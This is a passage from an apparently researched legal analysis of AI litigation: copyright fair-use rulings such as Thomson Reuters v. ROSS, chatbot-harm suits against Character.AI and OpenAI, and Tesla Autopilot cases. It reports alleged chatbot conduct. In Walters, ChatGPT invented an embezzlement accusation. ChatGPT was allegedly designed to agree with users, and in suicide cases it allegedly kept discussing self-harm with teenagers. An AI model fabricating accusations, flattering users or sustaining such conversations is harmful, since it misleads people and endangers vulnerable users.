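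In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that ROSS then hired a contractor, whose writers produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge thought that, for 2,243 headnotes, the question was so similar to the headnote and so different from the judgment that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

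That judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use to a jury in 2023, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters had meant to license its headnotes for AI training, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI*. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against ROSS himself, but he still called the issues "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

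Fair use is a defence, so the copier has to prove it. In the second ruling, Bibas held that ROSS had not offered enough evidence that there was no potential market for licensing training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Every licence a developer buys makes it harder to prove that no such market exists.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* identifies this as the first US appeals decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Mills reports that the judges found the market for headnotes as training text to be "rapidly developing", noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on them, and did not think the lack of licences to outsiders disproved the market. The decision goes further than Gibson's theory, in which the law changes only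 after users buy licences, because the court counted a potential market even though the only known request for a licence had been turned down.

Mills's headline, that licensing markets block fair use for AI training, is too broad. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and did so to compete directly with their owner. ROSS ran advertisements comparing its service with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Unlike a chatbot, its software generated no new text. In April 2026 the same court had found that a website was likely protected by fair use when it republished technical standards that governments had written into building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result partly to the standards owner's failure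 to prove that the website had taken its market.

Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to written works, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the ruling does fair use a disservice and misapplies the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reflects the opposing view of rights holders. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other litigants to test the decision's reach almost immediately.

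The precedent binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but its practical effect is likely to be wider. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, where copyright owners can generally sue them. Gibson also predicted that users of copyrighted works who sell nationwide would follow the strictest court, so more litigation could expand owners' rights even if judges disagreed. AI developers are in a similar position because they can hardly train a separate model for each court's jurisdiction.

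ROSS fits Asay's description of a start-up willing to take a legal risk, and it gave the courts a case that larger companies had not. But the result favoured the copyright owner and came too late to matter to ROSS. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, described the company as bankrupt more than a year before the appeal ended.

### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

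The Authors Guild and authors including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued them that December. Both suits concern generative AI and were still pending in November 2026. Developers' willingness to copy has led to plenty of disputes but only one appeals ruling in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

That four-year wait is not slow by historical standards. Rosenblatt and Singer's *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* covers six technologies that changed how people get music, and measures the time from when each became a mass medium to the last important statute or court decision about it. Records took from 1901 to 1972. The shortest time was eight years, for services for sharing users' own uploads. Eight years from ChatGPT's release would be late 2030. Six technologies from one industry are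 a thin basis for a forecast, but they suggest that a wait of four years needs no special explanation such as licensing or settlement.

The New York suits will show whether the licences have influenced the law. Federal judges there have to follow two appeals decisions that treat licences very differently. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles for their files, partly because a market for licensing such copies was likely to develop. In 2006 it held that a copyright owner can't keep others out of a fair use market just by selling licences for transformative uses, meaning uses that serve a new purpose. OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers should therefore count for little if the judge regards training as transformative, but they may help to prove the case against the company if he doesn't.

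Gibson's proposed remedy would fit this choice. He wanted judges to ask why a licensing market exists. They would give it little weight when users bought licences out of fear of a lawsuit and put the copied material into new work, but would count it when somebody copied a whole work and added little. By that test, the ruling against ROSS looks right, and so does the refusal of both California judges to count lost fees. The test is harder to apply to language models, because developers copy whole books but do a great deal with them.

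Copyright owners are looking for claims that depend less on fair use. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 allege that the company broke their websites' terms of service and bypassed technical barriers to scraping. They might win on those claims even if training is fair use.

If OpenAI settled with the *Times*, the deal would probably include a licence, as the music settlements did. Other developers would then have to explain to a judge why they shouldn't pay for training data when OpenAI had agreed to.

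## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and the rulings they have produced

Copyright owners usually sue over lost money, and many can afford a long fight. People who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative are less well placed to sue, but since 2024 a growing number have done so. Their suits raise the question of what care an AI company owes its users, so they are the most direct test of the claim that caution leaves courts with nothing to rule on.

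### Counting suits and counting rulings

*Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), kept by the law professor Ed Lee, listed six product liability suits and six defamation suits when it began on 2 November 2025. Five days later, the site's count of product liability suits had risen to 13, because two groups of lawyers had filed seven against OpenAI on a single day. Fortune (2025) reported that those seven concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide.

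By May 2026, one tally of AI tort suits had passed 330, probably because it defined them broadly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) describes Lee's tracker as also covering suits over a defendant's own use of AI software. It would count a claim against a business that relied on a faulty program, though a chatbot maker may learn very little about its own duties from such a case.

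The best-defined group is the suits against OpenAI in California's state courts. One San Francisco judge now handles them together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. The proceeding had 12 suits in February 2026 and 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The number of suits can also overstate the number of separate legal questions. In April 2026, families brought seven federal suits against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Michigan Public, 2026). The law firm Edelson (2026) announced 30 more that September. All 37 concern one user's conversations with ChatGPT, and a single ruling on whether OpenAI should have reported her to the police could decide much of each case.

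Very few of these suits have produced a ruling on what a chatbot company owes anybody. Most of the orders so far deal with procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of a man who had killed his mother, although OpenAI argued that the suit was too similar to a case in state court (Courthouse News). The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account blocked while a woman who says he stalked her pursues her case, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Neither judge decided whether OpenAI was liable.

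### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he became attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and friends, and in February 2024 he died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

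Garcia argued that the app was a defective product, in part because it did not check users' ages and its characters behaved so much like people that a child could come to depend on them. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's words. Whether a chatbot is a product matters because, according to a presentation from George Mason University (2026), existing law on defective design and missing warnings would then apply to it, in some cases with punitive damages.

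On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A chatbot's sentence is harder to classify because the company's design choices shaped it. Conway also found that, on the facts alleged, the company owed a duty of care because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk the company could control.

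On free speech, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech so early in the case. Garcia's lawyers have overstated this win. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that helped represent Garcia, lists as a lesson of the case that the chatbot's output is not protected speech. But Conway only declined to rule that it was, and she could have changed her mind after hearing evidence about how the system works.

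In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and did so in November. In January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to settle five suits, including Garcia's. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the company and a law firm for the families praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety.

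The remaining precedent is one trial judge's opinion. It binds no other court and takes Garcia's account of the facts as true. Its product liability rulings are a federal judge's interpretation of Florida law, which the Florida Supreme Court could reject. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the speech question. A federal appeals ruling on that question would have bound federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Lawyers still use the opinion as a guide. For example, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites it in discussing the California suits.

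A plaintiff whose whole suit is dismissed can appeal at once, but a company that loses its motion to dismiss usually has to wait for a final judgment. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit applied that rule to Meta, which had appealed immediately after a judge denied it immunity under Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The court dismissed the appeals because it did not yet have jurisdiction.

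A chatbot company that loses the same argument in a western federal court will therefore face discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal, and it can settle at any point. Judges allow early appeals in exceptional cases, but otherwise the first appeals court opinions on chatbot injuries will tend to come from suits that plaintiffs lost early, which may not be the suits with the worst facts.

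### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence, so a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would not end the case.

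The dispute centres on safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say that OpenAI had technology to cut off conversations and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including its content blocking and users' access to emergency services.

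In its answer, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and points to problems he already had. Calvert reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm and directed him to people or crisis services more than 100 times. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use, which forbid using the service for self-harm and require a parent's consent for users under 18. So the dispute is mostly about whether the safeguards were good enough, given that the conversations kept going. A verdict on that question would not be a precedent, but it would be more useful to other companies than anything decided in Garcia's case.

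That verdict is now further off than it looked in 2025. Seven other plaintiffs asked for one judge to hear the California suits. OpenAI supported them, while the Raines and one other plaintiff, First County Bank, objected. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on 3 February and froze all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over. During the freeze nobody could challenge the complaints or file discovery motions. The Raines probably had the most to lose from waiting, because their suit was the oldest of the 12.

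The lawyers who wanted coordination argued that it would prevent inconsistent rulings and that there was little appellate authority on harm from chatbots. Consistent rulings help the parties, but coordination also reduces the number of rulings. Thirty-three suits before different judges might have produced several opinions on whether ChatGPT is a product, and a disagreement between judges would have pressed an appeals court to step in. A single judge may issue only one opinion, and it will come later. However, Murphy designated one appeals court to review the cases, and a published opinion from that court would bind every trial court in California.

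Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the coordinated cases. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits, then about two dozen, could reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. In early August, Schulman approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member committee, and warned them against disagreement and delay (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). He does not appear to have ruled on the complaints by early December.

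The first question will probably be whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI describes it in its filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If OpenAI wins this point, the strict liability claims will fail. The negligence claims will remain, but the families will have to show what a reasonable company would have done, and they will need OpenAI's internal records to do it.

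*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute may each suit different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. That seems sensible as policy, but it would make an early ruling on a companion chatbot less useful to a company that sells a different kind of AI product.

The speech defence could end far more claims. Calvert argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and that this would defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiffs could show incitement to violence. Others disagree, including Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, who told Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that calling the output speech would not automatically protect it, since some states make it a crime to tell somebody to commit suicide. Conway's distinction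 between the app's design and what the chatbot expresses might let a court avoid most of this argument, at least for claims about age checks and crisis alerts.

### Ten states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Rinkerman (2026) calls this the first such suit by a state and notes that Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, and Oregon followed on 17 November. Oregon is seeking stronger safeguards as well as money (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)). The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the claim at $2.035 billion.

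The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, and it may not matter whether ChatGPT is a product. Courts could therefore rule on these suits without deciding the questions that are delaying the families' cases.

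These lawsuits could also give companies a bad incentive. If courts hold OpenAI liable for the gap between what it promised and what it delivered, a company can close that gap by improving its safeguards or, more cheaply, by promising less.

The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Eight judges will therefore consider nearly the same facts under eight consumer protection laws, which is the opposite of what California did. If the suits last long enough, they will provide something close to a controlled comparison of how courts in different states treat the same conduct. In August 2026 state attorneys general settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, and Bernard and Hendrix find many of the same claims in the new complaints.

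### Defamation: a judgment for OpenAI

One early suit against a chatbot company reached a judgment. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a gun rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had embezzled money from the group. The journalist checked, found the accusation was false and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. In January 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the suit, and both sides then gathered evidence in discovery.

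On 19 May 2025, two days before Conway's ruling in Florida, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI for several independent reasons. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes and he had soon established that the answer was false. Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently, and OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors. Cason reasoned that treating the release of a system that sometimes makes false statements as negligent in itself would replace the negligence standard with strict liability. Walters also admitted that he had lost no money.

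This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards deprive courts of cases. OpenAI's warnings and its work on accuracy did not prevent the lawsuit, but they helped the company win it and gave the judge a reason to address what care requires. The ruling does not bind other courts, and other judges may find it less persuasive when the facts are less favorable to the developer.

The facts in OpenAI's case were about as favorable to a defendant as they could be, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI fought a man who had lost nothing, while Character.AI and Google settled with the mother of a dead teenager. Hylton's model of selective settlement predicts this pattern, though two cases are too few to confirm it.

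A suit against Google may provide a harder test. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over false statements by Google's chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. One of them is Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself. Adams would not reject that theory before discovery, so it remains undecided. Starbuck also sued Meta but dropped that suit after a settlement in August 2025.

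### Suits over too little caution

Apart from the defamation cases and the suits over legal and medical advice, most plaintiffs allege that the company released its chatbot without enough testing or protection. The request to coordinate the California cases alleges that OpenAI designed and distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". It also criticises features that OpenAI added to make ChatGPT more appealing, such as a memory for personal details and a habit of agreeing with the user. If the allegations are true, these suits arose because the company was not cautious enough.

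The claims in these lawsuits are only allegations, and a record made up of lawsuits can't show the harm done by too much caution. A person whom a chatbot refuses to help generally has no legal claim, because the company never owed them an answer. Someone who would have benefited from a companion chatbot that no company dared to release can't sue either. The record refutes the strong claim that caution has left courts without cases about chatbot injuries, but it can't show whether caution has kept other useful products off the market and the disputes they would have caused out of court.

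Some of the suits show that caution can create disputes. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities. The flag, produced by a safeguard that worked up to a point, is their evidence that the company knew something. In another suit, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company that does not monitor its users can make that argument more easily.

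If a court held OpenAI liable for ignoring its own flags, companies would have a reason to report more of what they flag, but also to monitor less. The court could avoid discouraging monitoring by requiring companies of OpenAI's size to monitor for threats, but that would be a much larger duty and would seriously reduce the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong. Either ruling would help define a company's duty to act on threats, a question that would not have come up so clearly if OpenAI had done no monitoring.

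### Whether better safeguards will end the supply

A defender of the first claim can reply that these cases come from an early, careless period. Character.AI no longer offers open-ended chat to minors, other companies have added parental controls and crisis alerts, and a California statute on companion chatbots now requires some precautions. If the safeguards work, fewer people will be hurt and fewer will sue, perhaps before any appeals court has ruled.

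A settlement ended Garcia's suit two months after Character.AI's ban took effect. The timing gives this argument some force, but the ban could not have ended the suit, because Sewell had died before the company introduced it. New safeguards can prevent future injuries but don't undo past ones, and families often take a year or more to find out what a relative said to a chatbot and to find a lawyer. A year after the Raines sued, plaintiffs' lawyers still expected the number of California suits to double.

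New safeguards have not stopped the injuries either, if the plaintiffs are right. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI published its list of improvements. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's conversations with ChatGPT. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him in philosophical terms and did not end the conversation. Their suit is one of several that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, and it will let a court consider the later safeguards as well as the earlier ones.

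Safeguards added later can help plaintiffs in older cases. American courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. But California's supreme court held in 1974 that this protection does not apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines may be able to show the jury what OpenAI changed after their son's death as evidence that the earlier design was defective. Otherwise, they may have to use the changes for narrower purposes, such as proving that a better safeguard was feasible, which gives OpenAI another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service.

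One company's safeguards also affect other companies through industry custom. Character.AI's ban on minors gives plaintiffs an argument against any competitor that still admits them, even if nobody sues Character.AI again. Courts could come to treat such a ban as a legal duty before anyone knows whether teenagers are better off without the chatbots.

### What arbitration clauses remove

Chatbot companies can also keep disputes out of court by contract. In 2025, OpenAI's terms required most American users to take disputes to private arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days, and they barred class actions. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, and the public seldom sees the reasoning.

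The clauses have had limited effect on the suits described here because many of the plaintiffs never accepted them. States are not parties to a user's contract, and neither are the families of people a user shot, a woman a user stalked or a man about whom a chatbot made false statements. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, though companies may resist. In September 2025 a mother from Texas told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had pushed her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15, and that those terms capped its liability at $100. The company denied having claimed that limit in her case.

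When an adult who agreed to arbitrate dies, whether the relatives' claims go to a jury or an arbitrator can depend on the state. California treats a wrongful death claim as belonging to the relatives, so the dead person's agreement usually doesn't bind them, but it may cover claims they bring on the dead person's behalf. In Texas, the agreement generally binds the relatives too.

A company may have more trouble enforcing an arbitration clause in a contract it did not sign. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, although the judge dismissed the antitrust claim itself. This was not an injury case, but OpenAI and Microsoft are both defendants in some of the coordinated suits, so Microsoft could face the same problem there.

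The clauses most affect adults who used a chatbot, came to harm and survived. Several of the California plaintiffs fit that description, including Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden, who sued in their own names. If OpenAI enforces its terms against people like them, courts may decide much about what a chatbot company owes children and bystanders but little about what it owes adults, who make up most of its users. OpenAI can waive the clause in any case it wants a court to decide.

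## Driver-assistance crashes: cases settled before verdict

Families began suing chatbot companies over injuries only in 2024, so it is too early to say how long the legal questions will stay open. Suits over driver-assistance software are older. Tesla's Autopilot, released in 2015, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Some drivers come to trust it and stop watching. Victims and their families have been suing Tesla since 2019, yet no appeals court appears to have decided whether Autopilot's design is defective.

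### Seven fatal crashes

*Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (Nayak, 2023) listed five pending suits over fatal Autopilot crashes. The table adds the suit that had just ended in a verdict and one over a later crash. For suits still pending, the last column gives their status at the date shown.

| Person killed | Crash | Suit filed | Outcome or position |
|---|---|---|---|
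| Walter Huang | 2018, California: hit a concrete barrier | April 2019 | Tesla settled on the eve of trial, April 2024 |
| Jeremy Banner | 2019, Florida: drove under a lorry | August 2019 | Appeals court ruled out punitive damages, February 2025 |
| Micah Lee | 2019, California: left the road and hit a tree | 2020 | Jury found for Tesla, October 2023 |
| Naibel Benavides Leon | 2019, Florida: standing by a parked car that a Tesla hit | April 2021 | Jury awarded $243 million, August 2025; Tesla appealed |
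| Jovani Maldonado | 2019, California: in a pickup that a Tesla hit | February 2021 | Tesla settled, 2025 |
| Jenna Monet | 2019, Indiana: hit a parked fire engine | February 2022 | Waiting for a trial date, November 2023 |
| Genesis Mendoza Martinez | 2023, California: hit a parked fire engine | 2024 | Tesla settled, September 2026 |

California juries decided two suits over Tesla's self-driving features in 2023, though some press reports get this history wrong. Insurance Journal, for example, reported in 2026 that earlier suits had ended without a trial. In the Lee case, *Molander v. Tesla*, Lee's Model 3 swerved off a freeway, hit a tree and caught fire. Two passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, survived with serious injuries and sought $400 million. Their lawyer argued that a manufacturing defect had turned the wheel sharply. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking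 and that nobody had shown Autopilot was on. A Riverside jury found for Tesla that October, on its fourth day of deliberations. Earlier that year, a Los Angeles jury had also sided with Tesla in a suit over a nonfatal crash.

Neither win gave other carmakers much guidance. The *Molander* jurors may have thought that Autopilot worked properly or that Lee had never switched it on. If they thought Lee had never switched it on, their verdict would not be a judgment on Autopilot's design.

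Two verdicts in seven suits is a high rate for American litigation. Few federal civil cases reach trial, and state courts try a somewhat larger share. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that in 2005 trials ended about 3% of injury, contract and property suits in the states' general trial courts. At that rate, the chance of even one trial in seven suits would be about one in five. All seven suits involved deaths that reporters noticed, so lawyers probably fought them harder than most. Jury trials, which Fortune (2025) called rare for Tesla, are rare for almost every defendant.

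### How *Benavides v. Tesla* reached a jury

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo with Autopilot on. While on the phone to an airline, he dropped the handset and bent down to find it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour on a road where Autopilot would have held it to 45. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck a young couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered severe injuries.

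Benavides's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. They also settled with McGee. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in Miami, let their claims against Tesla for defective design and failure to warn go to trial. She dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and of negligent misrepresentation about Autopilot. The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and nothing suggested that either victim had.

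The design claim was that Autopilot's safeguards were weak. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for limited-access highways, but the software let drivers switch it on anywhere, including the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The system for checking drivers' attention was also easy to get around. Drivers who ignored its warnings received a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off, but Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that they could get it back by shifting into park and then into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

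Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. He had admitted that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away and that nothing had stopped him from braking. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one cause, and that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other explanation to reach a jury. They had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

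On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant question, which the jury had to consider, was whether ordinary drivers knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's own surveys had found that many consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself. Bloom cited Judge Conway's five-week-old opinion in the Character.AI case for the rule that people who already know of a risk can't blame a missing warning. Character.AI later settled that suit.

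The hardest issue for Bloom was punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. In Florida car cases, the plaintiff must show a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Four months earlier, a state appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in the Banner case, reasoning that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met every industry standard. Bloom distinguished that decision because it came before the family had developed its evidence, whereas the Benavides plaintiffs could show that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it. After a 2016 crash, federal investigators had recommended that Tesla restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for.

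### The $60 million offer and the verdict

The plaintiffs were willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The plaintiffs' losses were about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

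Tesla's refusal to settle was less foolish than the result suggests. The Banner decision gave its lawyers a reason to expect no punitive damages, and without them, losing would have cost the company less than the offer. Had the lawyers expected a loss to cost the full $243 million, refusing would have made sense only if they thought the chance of losing was below about one in four, ignoring legal fees and publicity.

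Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up its chief executive, Elon Musk, and by suggesting that Tesla had hidden crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla that October for "willful" violations over the data, because a researcher had recovered files that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had called its failure to produce them a mistake. An early settlement would have left those files unseen. On 20 February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

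### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Business groups and three states filed briefs supporting the company in July 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) raises the objection that matters most for other new technologies. The plaintiffs said the Model S should have had three more safeguards: a limit on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They did not say every car needs these. The Chamber concludes that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had left Autopilot out, and that companies will respond by withholding features that save lives.

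A driver in an ordinary car knows that nobody else is steering. A company that sells a feature which tempts people to look away has created a new risk. It is fair to expect the company to guard against that risk, even if it doesn't owe the same safeguards in cars without the feature. The safeguards would still make the feature more expensive to offer, which would put off some companies.

The two sides also disagree about what was possible in 2019. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product. The Chamber argues that the three safeguards were not industry custom and that no car on sale that year would have prevented the crash. But since 2017 General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's face. That system would not have switched on where McGee crashed, though he might still have hit the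 Tahoe while driving without it. The Chamber's argument is stronger on automatic braking, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, addresses only punitive damages. It argues that courts should not award them when a manufacturer met industry standards, when it took steps to reduce the risk, or when someone else was mainly to blame. The first exemption would let companies that write their own industry's standards avoid punitive damages by agreeing to do very little. Carmakers largely write their own standards for driver assistance, and AI companies largely do so for chatbots.

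Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, but the Chamber argues that she should have used only Tesla's share. Otherwise, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Using Tesla's share, the cap would be $127.7 million and the total about $170 million. The business groups also argue that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount Tesla owes in compensation, for a total of about $85 million. Tesla would owe less than the $60 million offer only if the court removed punitive damages altogether, overturned the verdict or ordered a new trial that went better for Tesla.

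The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed, or the punitive award cut to three times Tesla's share. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

Any ruling will come more than seven years after the crash. It may also leave the design question unresolved, since the judges might address only the punitive award, and even a ruling on the design would not bind Florida's state courts.

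### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla has settled several suits since August 2025. EVXL's *Tesla Settles Florida Teen Wrongful Death Case Hours Before Trial* cites a Reuters report that Tesla settled two California Autopilot cases in 2025, one over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. Like Benavides, he was not in the Tesla and had never agreed to rely on its software.

The Florida case in EVXL's headline concerned a speed limiter, not Autopilot. Edgar Monserratt Martinez, 18, died in 2018 as a passenger in a Tesla that took a bend at 116 miles per hour. The driver's parents had asked for a device limiting the car to 85, and a Tesla technician had allegedly disabled it. In 2022, a jury in a suit by the driver's family found Tesla only 1% responsible for the crash, making it liable for about $105,000 of the $10.5 million. Tesla settled with Monserratt's family in April 2026, after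 jury selection had begun. A passenger is a more sympathetic victim than a speeding driver, but Tesla's willingness to pay probably also reflects what had happened in Miami.

In June 2026 Tesla settled a suit over Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance system. Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, reports that the crash happened in Arizona in 2023. The crash had led to a defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The settlement ended the suit, but a private settlement can't stop a regulator's investigation.

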